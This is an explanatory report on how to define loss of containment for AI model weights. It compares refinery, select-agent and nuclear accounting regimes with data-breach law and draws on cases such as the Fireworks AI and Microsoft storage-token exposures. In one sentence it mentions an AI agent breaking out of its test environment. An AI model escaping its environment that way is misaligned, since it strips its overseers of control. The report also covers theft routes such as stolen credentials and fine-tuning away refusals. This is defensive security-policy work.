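# Defining loss of containment for AI model weights held behind logical controls

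## Model weights and the controls that confine them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model, so developers of the most capable systems try to keep the weights within a limited set of machines and accounts. In the chemical, biological and nuclear industries, "loss of containment" means that a dangerous material has escaped the vessel or barrier around it. No law or technical standard appears to define the phrase for weights. It fits them awkwardly because weights are files, and a thief can copy a file while leaving the original in place. Deciding what should count as losing them requires some knowledge of what the weights are, where they are stored and what keeps them there.

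### What the holder of the weights gets

Training starts with a program whose numbers, called weights, are more or less random. The program makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions on enough text, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, described them as combining all the costly ingredients of a model: computing power, data and engineers' improvements.

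Rebuilding a model without its weights requires all those ingredients again. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. These figures are from 2024 and concern models that have since been replaced, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. Copying the weights is cheaper still, because those of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time)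 run to terabytes, which fit on ordinary commercial drives.

Someone with a stolen copy of a model's weights can avoid most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model through the developer's interface, the developer can screen requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts. These controls are in software around the model, so a stolen copy runs without them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and the weights retain that training, but the holder can train the model further until it stops refusing.

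In "LLMjacking", criminals take over a company's account with a model provider and resell access to it. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and about $1 million in total for some victims. The victim can stop this by revoking the access, but nobody can revoke a copy of the weights.

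### One set of weights, many copies

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own machines, serves it from a cloud provider and lets one partner company host it as well. During training, the software periodically saves a snapshot of the weights so that a hardware fault does not destroy months of work. The late snapshots are nearly as valuable as the finished model, and the training software, the researchers who test them and the storage administrators can all read them. Backups put more copies at a second site, where the backup software and the people who run it also have access. An old backup may keep its original permissions after someone has tightened the rules on the main store.

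Serving a model creates many copies of its weights. Each group of servers that answers users must load the weights into its chips' memory, and a busy service runs many such groups. A service with three hundred groups has three hundred copies in memory, and often more on local disks. The deployment software and the engineers on call can reach these copies. If the servers belong to a cloud provider, some of its administrators may also be able to reach the weights, as may the software that divides its machines among customers. The provider also brings its own staff, accounts and suppliers.

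Researchers have found weaknesses in these later stages in practice. In 2024 the security firm Wiz described how its researchers had uploaded malicious models to the shared hosting platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broken out of the software compartment that separates one customer from another, and reached other customers' private models. The platforms fixed the flaws, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). A year later Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked passwords, keys or other secrets on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One company had left behind access tokens that would have let an outsider open a thousand private models without breaking in, as ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) recounts.

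The breach of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, is a clear recent example of risk passing along a chain of suppliers. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On October 24, an attacker reached its development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them. One customer, the coding company Cursor, had given Fireworks a key to a shared storage area. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), an attacker used that key to copy the contents, found more credentials in them and used those to get into Cursor's own tools. The storage area held records of coding sessions and no weights, but weights shared in the same way would have been just as easy to copy.

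The containment boundary is the stated set of systems, people and keys within which the weights may be read. How the developer states it determines what counts as a loss. If the developer in the example included only its own machines, every routine delivery to the cloud provider would count as a loss, and the term would be useless. If it included "our partners" without naming accounts and keys, nobody could tell afterwards whether a given reader had been inside the boundary. The boundary can also include far fewer people than use the model. RAND noted that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can offer staff an interface that runs the model without giving them the file.

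### Logical and physical containment

Model weights can be contained physically, with walls, locks, guards and hardware disconnected from outside networks, or logically, with permissions, encryption, key custody and network rules. Frontier developers depend heavily on logical containment because customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which, as RAND pointed out, limits how far anyone can isolate it.

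Permissions are lists of which accounts may read, change or delete a file. The system checks the credential presented, such as a password or an access key, and not the person presenting it, so an attacker with a valid credential gets the same access as its owner. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber, another Fireworks customer, had built for the vendor, and that Uber's alerts never fired.

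Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Encryption at rest protects the file in storage, so a thief who steals the disk without the key can't read the weights. To run the model, however, the chips need the unscrambled weights, which an ordinary server holds in memory, where an administrator with enough control of the machine may be able to read them. Encryption in use reduces this risk by using special processors that keep the memory scrambled and unscramble the data only within a protected part of the chip. The machine can also be required to prove which software it is running before it receives the key. The protection then depends on the chip's design and on that software having no flaw that leaks the weights.

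Key custody covers who holds the decryption keys and who can order their use. A developer can keep the keys in a dedicated device that never reveals them, or require two people to approve each release of a key. It can also leave them with the cloud provider that stores the encrypted files, which is convenient but puts the provider inside the boundary. In general, anyone who can get the file decrypted counts as a reader, even if they aren't on the permission list.

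Outbound network limits can allow traffic only to named destinations or cap its speed. A speed cap relies on the size of the weights, which RAND expected to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Copying out a two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. A cap of ten megabits per second lengthens that to more than 18 days but still leaves room for some 200,000 words of ordinary answers each second. The cap has to apply to the whole system, because an attacker who controls a hundred servers, each with its own ten-megabit cap, could still copy the weights in about four and a half hours.

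Real systems combine physical and logical containment. The device that protects the keys sits in a rack in a building, where someone with a badge can walk up to it. Access through the door in turn depends on a logical control, because the badge reader is a computer with a permission list.

Insider cases don't fit the distinction neatly either. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an engineer then working at OpenAI, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly reached model weights, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which relays reporting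 by Vox. The same article says that outsiders got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in under 12 hours. Neither event shows that anyone crossed a boundary around model weights, but a recording or a message archive can contain the secrets that such a boundary depends on.

The boundary concerns who may read the weights, not what the running model may do. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment, as in the attack that led to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is therefore a separate matter.

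### How strong the controls are: RAND's five levels

Describing model weights as "confined" is meaningless without specifying the attacker. RAND's study defines five security levels, each by the most capable attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
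| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly those of states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The table draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from national security bodies. RAND listed the ways an attacker might obtain weights, then asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The published scores are rounded averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND treats the classes of attacker as thresholds on a continuum. The levels therefore reflect informed judgement rather than measured failure rates, and a criminal who gets lucky could still steal weights from a developer that meets level 3.

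The levels are also easy to misapply when a model has many copies. A developer may protect its training cluster to level 4 while a partner guards the same weights to level 2. An attacker will prefer the partner, so the weights are protected only to level 2. RAND wrote mainly for AI organisations securing their own systems, so applying the scale across a whole chain of custody goes beyond its text.

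RAND's June 2024 revision only added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and added to the appendix on attacks. Some developers have adopted the scale. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework to specify how much security a model should have once it reaches particular dangerous capabilities. The framework is the company's own policy, not a legal standard.

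### The public record of stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by governments, stated that as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if "theft" means that an intruder broke in. Meta had been sending LLaMA's weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through people who were allowed to have them. A definition of loss limited to break-ins would exclude these cases, which are the best documented.

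In September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that extortion gangs had stolen proprietary AI data, including models, during the second quarter and had threatened to publish it. The victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The article names no company or model, and "models" could cover anything from a large language model to a small program that sorts medical images. The report is therefore decent evidence that criminals now steal some kind of model weights, but very weak evidence that they steal frontier weights.

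Fireworks comes closer to a named case. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On November 9 it revised this, saying the early October breach had "impacted" secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) and TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* both quote that wording. David writes that the attacker reached "incomplete model weights", and a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, also describes unauthorised access to incomplete weights. The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights among the compromised data but omits the word "incomplete", which makes a doubtful case sound clear.

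It is unclear from these accounts whether the weights left Fireworks' systems, what was missing from them, and whether anyone could run what remained. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the only secret part may have been the changes customers made through further training. On the public record to mid-November 2026, an intruder probably reached some customers' weights at a hosting company, but no frontier developer appears to have confirmed that an intruder copied its weights.

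## Loss of containment in physical industries, and what differs for files

An intruder reached some customers' weights at Fireworks, and the public accounts do not establish whether a copy left. That doubt would be less likely in a refinery, because oil that has leaked from a tank is no longer in it, and someone can measure how much is missing. Definitions of loss in refining depend little on measuring what is missing, while those in nuclear accounting depend on it almost entirely. Laboratory biology has had to deal with material that multiplies.

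### Refineries: a release from the vessel

The American Petroleum Institute, the trade body of the US oil industry, publishes Recommended Practice 754, a set of safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. It first appeared in 2010, and its third edition came out in August 2021, according to the trade publication Inspectioneering. The institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), which follows that edition, defines loss of primary containment as an "unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from primary containment". Primary containment means a tank, pipe, rail car or other equipment meant to hold material.

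The word "any" makes the definition broad enough to include steam, hot water and compressed air, which are neither toxic nor flammable. A release counts even if nobody is hurt. A plant first establishes that something got out, then uses tiers of consequence to rate how serious it was.

Many sites also have secondary containment, such as an earth bank around a storage tank to catch spills. Oil caught by the bank has still left primary containment, so the plant records a loss even if all the oil stays on site. When a safety valve opens to relieve dangerous pressure, the discharge is also a loss of primary containment because it is unplanned, even though the valve worked as intended. Under the guide, a release lasts until the flow stops, even if the material is caught before then.

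The guide treats planned movements differently. It excludes routine emissions that a permit allows, and it excludes road and rail transport except while the vehicle is connected to the plant, connecting or disconnecting, or serving as on-site storage. It sets the boundary between transport and the plant at the first or last step of the loading procedure, such as setting the wheel chocks.

The American Petroleum Institute uses a wider term, "process safety event", that includes near misses. It covers releases and anything unwanted that might have let material out under slightly different conditions. A corroded pipe that an inspector finds before it leaks could therefore be a process safety event without being a loss of containment.

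### Laboratories: theft, loss and release

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a potentially severe threat to public health, animals or plants. *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2005), section 73.19 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires laboratories that hold them to notify the federal select agent programme and law enforcement immediately on discovering a theft or loss. They must do so even if they have already recovered the material or know who took it.

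A laboratory must report a release if the agent has got "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area" or if a worker has come into contact with it on the job, which can happen with every barrier intact. The regulation's term for such contact is "occupational exposure", whereas exposure of weights means that an unauthorised party could have read them. For a theft or loss, the laboratory estimates how much has gone and when. For a release, it also reports how many people may have been in contact with the agent and what hazards remain. It then submits a full form within seven calendar days.

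The section does not define "theft" or "loss". In an older edition of their guidance for the form, APHIS and CDC, the two agencies that run the programme, defined theft as unauthorised removal and loss as a failure to account for the agent. A laboratory that can't find a vial has therefore had a loss, whether a thief took it or a technician put it in the wrong freezer.

In January 2024 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed adding fuller definitions to the regulation itself. The proposed rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), would count equipment failure as a release if the laboratory could reasonably anticipate that the agent had escaped, even if nobody found the agent outside. It also defined "discovery" as finding an agent that the finder did not know existed, such as a vial not listed in the laboratory's inventory. The final rule,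 published that December as the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), changed only the list of agents and left the definitions to a separate rule.

The idea of discovery would be useful for weights. An engineer who finds a forgotten snapshot in an old backup has discovered a copy that nobody was deliberately guarding, but this is not a loss.

### Nuclear accounting: a difference in the books

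Nuclear accounting starts from the stock records and looks for gaps in them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary, quoting the agency's model agreement with states, defines material unaccounted for as "the difference between book inventory and physical inventory". The operator calculates it for a material balance area, a part of the site where someone can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. The calculation covers the period between two physical stocktakes:

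Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes uranium fuel begins the year with 500 kg. It receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg, so according to its records it should have 550 kg. Staff measure 547 kg at the stocktake, which leaves 3 kg unaccounted for.

The 3 kg difference is not yet evidence of theft, because powder clings to pipes and filters and every weighing has some error. The IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to close its balance with a relative standard deviation of 0.3%. For the 1,200 kg that came in, one standard deviation is 3.6 kg, which is more than the difference. A gap of 15 kg would be about four standard deviations and would need an explanation. A thief could take a kilogram at a time, so it is also worth adding up the differences over several periods.

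The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats material unaccounted for as an estimate of how much might have been available to divert, not as an indication in itself that anyone diverted it. For separate, identifiable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for should be zero. Any other figure points to a problem, which may be only a bookkeeping mistake.

### The same balance for a copied file

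Files are separate items too, but the stricter standard can miss a theft because copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose a developer starts the month with 12 copies of a model's weights inside its containment boundary, makes five more for backups and new servers, and deletes three. During the month, an intruder reads one of those copies and sends a duplicate to a server abroad. The developer's records still list 14 copies, and a search of every disk finds 14.

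| | Uranium plant (kg) | Weights (copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 12 |
| Receipts or new copies | +1,200 | +5 |
| Shipments or deletions | −1,150 | −3 |
| Book stock | 550 | 14 |
| Closing count | 547 | 14 |
| Unaccounted for | 3 | 0 |

The developer's balance shows no discrepancy even though a copy has been stolen. The intruder made a fifteenth copy and sent it out, and neither action was recorded. The first should have raised the book stock by one and the second should have lowered it by one, so omitting both leaves the balance unchanged. More careful counting would not help. A large enough theft of uranium will show up in the balance despite measurement noise, but this theft does not show up even though the file count is exact.

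Nuclear accounting has an entry for material created inside the area, because reactors make plutonium. The operator can calculate the amount from the reactor's operating records. Copying a file, however, uses up nothing from which someone could later calculate the number of copies made.

Counting copies cannot show that nobody has taken the weights, but it still has some uses. If the intruder had left a duplicate on an internal disk to collect later, the search would have found 15 copies against 14 in the records. The result would be minus one, which in nuclear terms is a gain. If someone had carried off a disk holding the only copy of a snapshot, the result would be plus one. A count can also reveal forgotten copies.

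### Testing the analogy property by property

Stock counts work because material is conserved, but living pathogens, like files, break this rule. A thief can take a few bacteria from a culture and grow them elsewhere while the original vial looks untouched. This is probably why the select agent programme treats toxins differently, exempting small amounts of some of them. The Federal Register rule of December 2024 raised the limit for one group, the short paralytic alpha conotoxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams. A limit in milligrams makes sense for a toxin because it cannot multiply, but makes very little sense for a bacterium. Living pathogens are therefore the closest match for weights among the materials that the three regimes cover.

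Dispersal and decay reduce the danger from many physical releases. A gas cloud thins as it spreads, often until it is harmless. Radioactive material decays, though plutonium-239, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, decays too slowly for waiting to be a solution. Files do not thin out or decay. Each recipient gets the whole model, and every copy is as good as the first. Stolen weights do lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that could help someone do a particular kind of damage can still do so years later. The API's way of timing a release is unsuitable for files because the transfer may last a few hours, while the consequences can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

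Recovery also differs. A crew can pump spilled oil out from behind a bank, and the police can return a stolen vial. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the original, so recovery would mean erasing every outside copy, and seizing one disk reveals little about the others. However, if the thief has only an encrypted file and the developer destroys the key before the thief can get it, the copy is useless for as long as the encryption holds. Stolen pathogens can also remain at large after a recovery, since the returned vial may not be the only culture left. This may help explain why the regulation requires a report even after recovery.

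The last property is that harm grows in proportion to the quantity released, which is only roughly true even of chemicals. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) pointed out that a small release of something highly toxic can do more harm than a much larger release of something harmless. For a single substance under the same conditions, though, more is usually worse. With weights, harm is closer to having a threshold. A small fragment may be worthless, a complete file gives its holder the model, and a second copy adds nothing for the same holder. The number of people who hold the file is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of terabytes that left.

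### What carries over

None of the three regimes was written for AI, so applying them to weights is an inference. But each depends on a boundary defined in advance. The boundary is equipment for the API, the barriers of a biocontainment area under the select agent rules, and an area on a plan for the IAEA. Nuclear practice also offers a helpful principle, that the boundary belongs where people can measure what crosses it. The IAEA handbook requires reports of material that enters or leaves a balance area but not of movements within it. A developer could likewise place the containment boundary where its systems can record every read and every outgoing transfer. A boundary around the whole company would not meet this standard if some company laptops keep no such records.

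The idea of an unplanned crossing also applies to weights. Sending weights to a cloud provider under contract resembles a permitted shipment, so it is not a loss of containment. But the two parties have to agree on which step transfers responsibility, as refiners do with wheel chocks. For weights, this might be when the provider's key system confirms receipt. As in the safety-valve example, a loss can also occur when a system works as intended. Suppose an automatic backup system responds to a power cut by copying the weights to a data centre outside the boundary. No attacker is involved, but nobody planned that particular transfer, so by the API's logic the developer should record a loss of containment and then give it a low severity.

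The physical regimes also require someone to record the event before anyone is injured. A refinery logs a steam leak, and a laboratory reports a missing vial on the day it notices. This requirement carries over to weights more completely than any other part of the regimes, because it doesn't depend on the properties of the material. It may matter more for weights, because their misuse could come months after the theft and be hard to trace to it.

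### Records in place of a stock count

If counting copies cannot reveal a theft, the developer has to count the events through which a theft could happen. The select agent programme does much of this alongside its inventories. A 2006 edition of its record-keeping rule in the Code of Federal Regulations required laboratories to keep a current list of everyone with approved access. They also had to log each entry into areas containing agents or toxins, with the person's name, any escort, and the date and time. They had to record who took toxins out of storage and who put them back, and the sender and recipient of any transfer within the organisation.

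Weights need similar records of access, keys and transfers. Access records show which account read the files, when and from which machine, and how much data it read. Key records show every time the system released a decryption key or used one on someone's behalf. Transfer records show each copy that left a store, who approved it, where it went and when someone deleted it. With these records, the developer can do a different kind of balance, comparing what happened with what it had authorised.

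Suppose the deployment plan for a month calls for 300 groups of servers to load the weights once each, and researchers have approval for ten test runs. The key system should have released the key 310 times, but it logged 312 releases. The two extra releases may be servers that crashed and restarted, or they may be an intruder decrypting the files. They are the closest equivalent to material unaccounted for, and they deserve the same caution because they show that someone had an opportunity to copy the weights but don't establish that anyone did.

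A difference of zero in this balance does not prove that the weights are safe either. An intruder who controls a server that has legitimately loaded the weights can read them from its memory without requesting the key again. An intruder with enough access can also delete log entries, so the logs should be stored where the administrators of the weights cannot change them. Measuring the volume of data leaving the network provides a separate check.

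The IAEA handbook treats accountancy as the fundamental safeguard for nuclear material, with containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras as important complements. For weights, surveillance has to be the main safeguard instead, and the inventory helps by showing which places need watching. The select agent rule in eCFR's *Incident response* would fit both approaches. It requires a laboratory's response plan to cover inventory discrepancies as well as theft, loss and release. A developer's plan could likewise treat an unexplained key release as a reason to investigate before anyone has decided how to classify it.

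### Whether to keep the analogy

The best argument for keeping the analogy is that the people at risk can be outsiders in both cases. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are strangers to the developer, like the people who live downwind of a chemical plant. Data-breach rules grew up largely to protect the people whom the data describe, such as patients or bank customers, but model weights mostly do not describe anyone. A rule that protects only people whose personal information leaked may therefore not cover anyone harmed by a stolen model.

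In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research makes a broader case for borrowing from these industries. Ortega argues that nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens can each, at worst, cause thousands of deaths in a short time, and that advanced AI may come to do so too. The incident rules in those fields should therefore be good templates for AI. Those rules set clear criteria in advance and include near misses.

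Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a system, arguing with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The proposal covers publicly deployed systems in general, but the idea extends easily to weights. If the case relied on filters in the developer's interface, a copy of the weights outside the boundary would immediately weaken it, because the copy runs without those filters.

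Two things can be equally dangerous and still escape in different ways, which weakens this argument. Comparable worst cases justify early notice and attention to near misses, but not borrowing measures of quantity or assuming that a release ends when the flow stops.

The case for dropping the physical analogy is strongest here, because data breach investigators have always dealt with things that can be stolen without being removed. They already ask which account read the file, whether a copy left and whether the thief could decrypt it, and these questions apply directly to weights. The physical vocabulary can also mislead people who have to act quickly. A manager who hears that engineers have "contained the leak" may believe that the danger is over, when the engineers have only revoked a password after the file was copied. Someone who asks whether anything is missing will be told no even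 after a theft, because the original file is still in place.

A regulator can draw on more than one tradition. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven US security regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, where much of what needs protecting is data. It found that successful regimes shared capable leadership, security requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. All four can apply to a drum of uranium or a database. But the study compared how regimes get organisations to comply and did not test which definition of loss works best, so it supports a mixture only indirectly.

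On balance, the physical industries are a better guide to when to report and whom the rule should protect, but data security offers better evidence of what happened. It seems reasonable to keep the phrase "loss of containment" for weights if its definition refers to a boundary and never to a missing quantity. A developer could then declare a loss even if it still had all its copies.

Some cases will still depend on how loss of containment is defined. Suppose a disk of encrypted weights disappears from a data centre while the key stays safe. Under the select agent guidance, this would be a loss as soon as the developer could not account for the disk. If the boundary is defined by who can read the weights, they may still be confined.

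## Definitions based on a breach of the boundary

A breach is the failure or bypass of a control that is part of the containment boundary. The missing disk of encrypted weights involves a breach, but whether it is also a loss of containment depends on what else the definition requires.

### Three conditions

A definition based on a breach can require any of the following:

- Control failure: a control that forms part of the boundary failed, or someone got round it.
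- Exposure: a control failed, and as a result someone outside the boundary could have read the weights.
- Crossing: a control failed, and as a result a readable copy of the weights ended up outside the boundary.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it, so every crossing is also an exposure. If the conditions omitted the word "readable", sending an encrypted file abroad without its key could count as a crossing but not an exposure.

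"Control" has to include written rules as well as technical measures. Otherwise, a researcher with valid permission could take a copy home without breaching any control, because the permission system would have worked as intended. The rule that copies stay inside the boundary is the control that fails in this case, as it is with the backup triggered by a power cut.

| Event | Control failure | Exposure | Crossing |
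|---|---|---|---|
| A server holding weights misses a security update, but a network filter still keeps outsiders away from it | Yes | No | No |
| An encrypted disk goes missing and the key stays safe | Yes | No | No |
| A public link to the weights works for a week, and nobody kept logs | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| A researcher with permission posts a copy online | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The two-part test in European data law

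Developers could adapt the definition of a personal data breach in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Article 4(12) defines it as "a breach of security leading to" the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The Polish data protection authority (UODO) explains in *What is a personal data breach?* that an event meets this definition only if it concerns personal data, has one of the listed results, and follows from a violation of security rules.

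Replacing "personal data" with "model weights" gives a usable template if the outcomes are limited to loss, disclosure and access. Destroying or altering weights can do serious damage, but it doesn't give them to anyone else.

The first part of the test separates decisions, whether lawful or unlawful, from security failures. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* points out that a company that processes personal data without a legal basis infringes the GDPR but does not necessarily have a data breach. Similarly, a developer that deliberately publishes its weights has not lost containment, even if the decision is unwise.

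The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) give "loss" a meaning that is helpful here. Data can be lost while it still exists, if the company responsible has lost control of it, access to it or possession of it. The guidelines give the example of a stolen device that holds a copy of a customer database. This reading doesn't require the company's own copy to be missing.

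The Board's treatment of uncertainty is harder to apply to weights. If an employee loses a USB key containing unencrypted personal data, the company often can't establish whether anyone read it. The company must still notify the authority, because it can be reasonably certain of an "availability breach", meaning that it has lost access to data. That reasoning fails for a file copied over a network, because the owner still has the original, so a definition for weights needs to list exposure as a separate result.

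It is less clear whether the GDPR already treats exposure as enough for a breach. The text lists access and disclosure, not the possibility of them. According to the compliance company ComplyCloud, the payment firm SLIMPAY reused customers' data for testing and left it on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. This counted as a breach even though there was no evidence of fraudulent use. But fraud comes after access, so the case shows only that a breach doesn't require proof of misuse. In practice, the burden of proof may narrow the gap between exposure and access. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company has to show that an event was not a personal data breach in the GDPR's sense, which is difficult if its logs are poor.

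### Potential access in the US federal definition

*Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017), the US Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-17-12 to federal agencies, covers any loss of control, compromise or similar event in which an unauthorised person "accesses or potentially accesses" personal information. The law firm Hunton noted that many state data breach laws are narrower.

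The memorandum also has a broader category, the "incident", which includes violations of a security policy that involve no personal information. An incident is therefore close to a control failure, and a breach is close to an exposure. The memorandum's examples of a breach include personal information that someone accidentally posts on a public website, which counts even if the agency can't show that anyone read it.

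The definition also explicitly counts it as a breach when an authorised user reads personal information, or could have read it, for an unauthorised purpose. For weights, this would include an engineer who is permitted to load a model for testing and uses that permission to copy it for a competitor.

The memorandum requires employees to report a suspected breach without waiting for confirmation. Someone who loses a phone holding personal information has to report it even if they expect to find it, because the agency may be able to erase the phone remotely. The agency then assesses how likely it is that anyone read the data, based on its encryption, its format, how long it was exposed and any evidence of misuse. Most of the uncertainty therefore affects how the agency assesses the risk, not how it decides whether there was a breach.

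### Why developers might watch their own controls

The main attraction of a breach-based definition is that the developer holds most of the evidence needed to apply it. The developer can check its own permissions, key records and network rules, but it can't inspect a thief's disk. It also doesn't need to know who the intruder was, what they wanted or whether they ran the model.

A breach also comes early in the sequence of events. Fireworks took almost five weeks after noticing the misuse of its credentials to say that the breach had affected customers' models. Under an exposure definition, it would have needed to establish only that the credentials could open customers' weights, which it could have done from its permission lists while the search for copied files continued.

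The definition also removes a reward for poor logging. A developer that keeps no logs will rarely record a loss if the definition requires proof that someone read the weights. Missing logs don't give it that advantage when exposure alone counts as a loss.

Much of the boundary may run through other companies' systems, where the developer cannot check the controls directly. Data protection rules address this problem by requiring suppliers to report breaches quickly. Under the OMB memorandum, agencies must require contractors, and subcontractors at any tier, to report suspected and confirmed breaches. The EDPB explains that, under the GDPR, a company that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach without first assessing the risk. A developer could put the same duty in its hosting contracts.

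### Microsoft's storage link

An exposure that Microsoft disclosed in September 2023 is a good test of these claims. Microsoft's AI researchers had published open-source code and image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading the models from the company's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives anyone who has it certain permissions over stored data. This token gave full control of the whole storage account, including permission to overwrite and delete files, although its creator could have limited it to reading the model files.

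Wiz, the security firm that found the link, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account also held 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) confirmed the backups and messages and stated that no customer data was exposed. Neither report mentions secret model weights, and the models on offer were meant to be public.

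The token first appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. On October 6, 2021, someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The link was usable for almost three years. The private data may have been exposed for less time, but neither account gives the date the backups went into storage.

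Wiz used the token to open some of the private data, but neither Wiz nor Microsoft says whether anyone else did. Microsoft concluded that there was no risk to customers, and it may have had no way to find out whether other people had opened the private files. Wiz explains that logging has to be switched on separately for each storage account, at extra cost, and that Azure's default metrics go back at most 93 days. The link worked for more than ten times that long. Wiz does not say whether Microsoft had fuller logs. People downloading the public models used the same link, so a simple count of requests would have revealed little about access to the private files.

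Suppose the private files had included the weights of an unreleased model. At one gigabit per second, an outsider could have copied all 38 terabytes in about three and a half days. Under a control-failure or exposure definition, the developer could declare a loss as soon as it learned about the link and date the loss to the first day that both the link and the weights were in place. Under a crossing definition, it would have to look for a copy before it could declare a loss.

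The only known outsider was Wiz, which had scanned just a small portion of the data, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Under a crossing definition, whether a developer had lost its weights could therefore depend on how many files a well-meaning researcher opened, which seems a poor test. Such a definition might also encourage researchers to open more files than they should. In a separate case of an over-permissive token, Microsoft told Trend Micro, another security firm, that researchers break its rules if they use a token to access other people's data, and that they can report a suspected token instead. Under an exposure definition, such a report could be enough to establish a loss of containment once the developer had confirmed the token's permissions.

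The case is less favourable to the claim that developers can observe their own controls. Azure doesn't record the creation of this type of token, so administrators can't list the tokens in circulation. The storage account's settings made it look private. Microsoft's scanner for such links in its public code had found this one, but the company wrongly treated the finding as a false positive. The exposure began early, as the argument for breach-based definitions predicts, but Microsoft acted on it only after an outsider reported it.

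A developer would therefore need to record the date the exposure began, which determines how much time an outsider had to copy the weights, and the date it was discovered, which shows how well the developer was monitoring for exposure.

Requiring harm would have created a different problem. The OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023) is an entry in an incident monitor that labels news articles automatically. The monitor labelled most of the coverage an "AI incident" because it treated the exposure itself as a harm, but it labelled Fortune's article "complementary information" because the article reported no harm. These labels are not the OECD's official view, but they suggest how easily a harm test can put the same facts in different categories.

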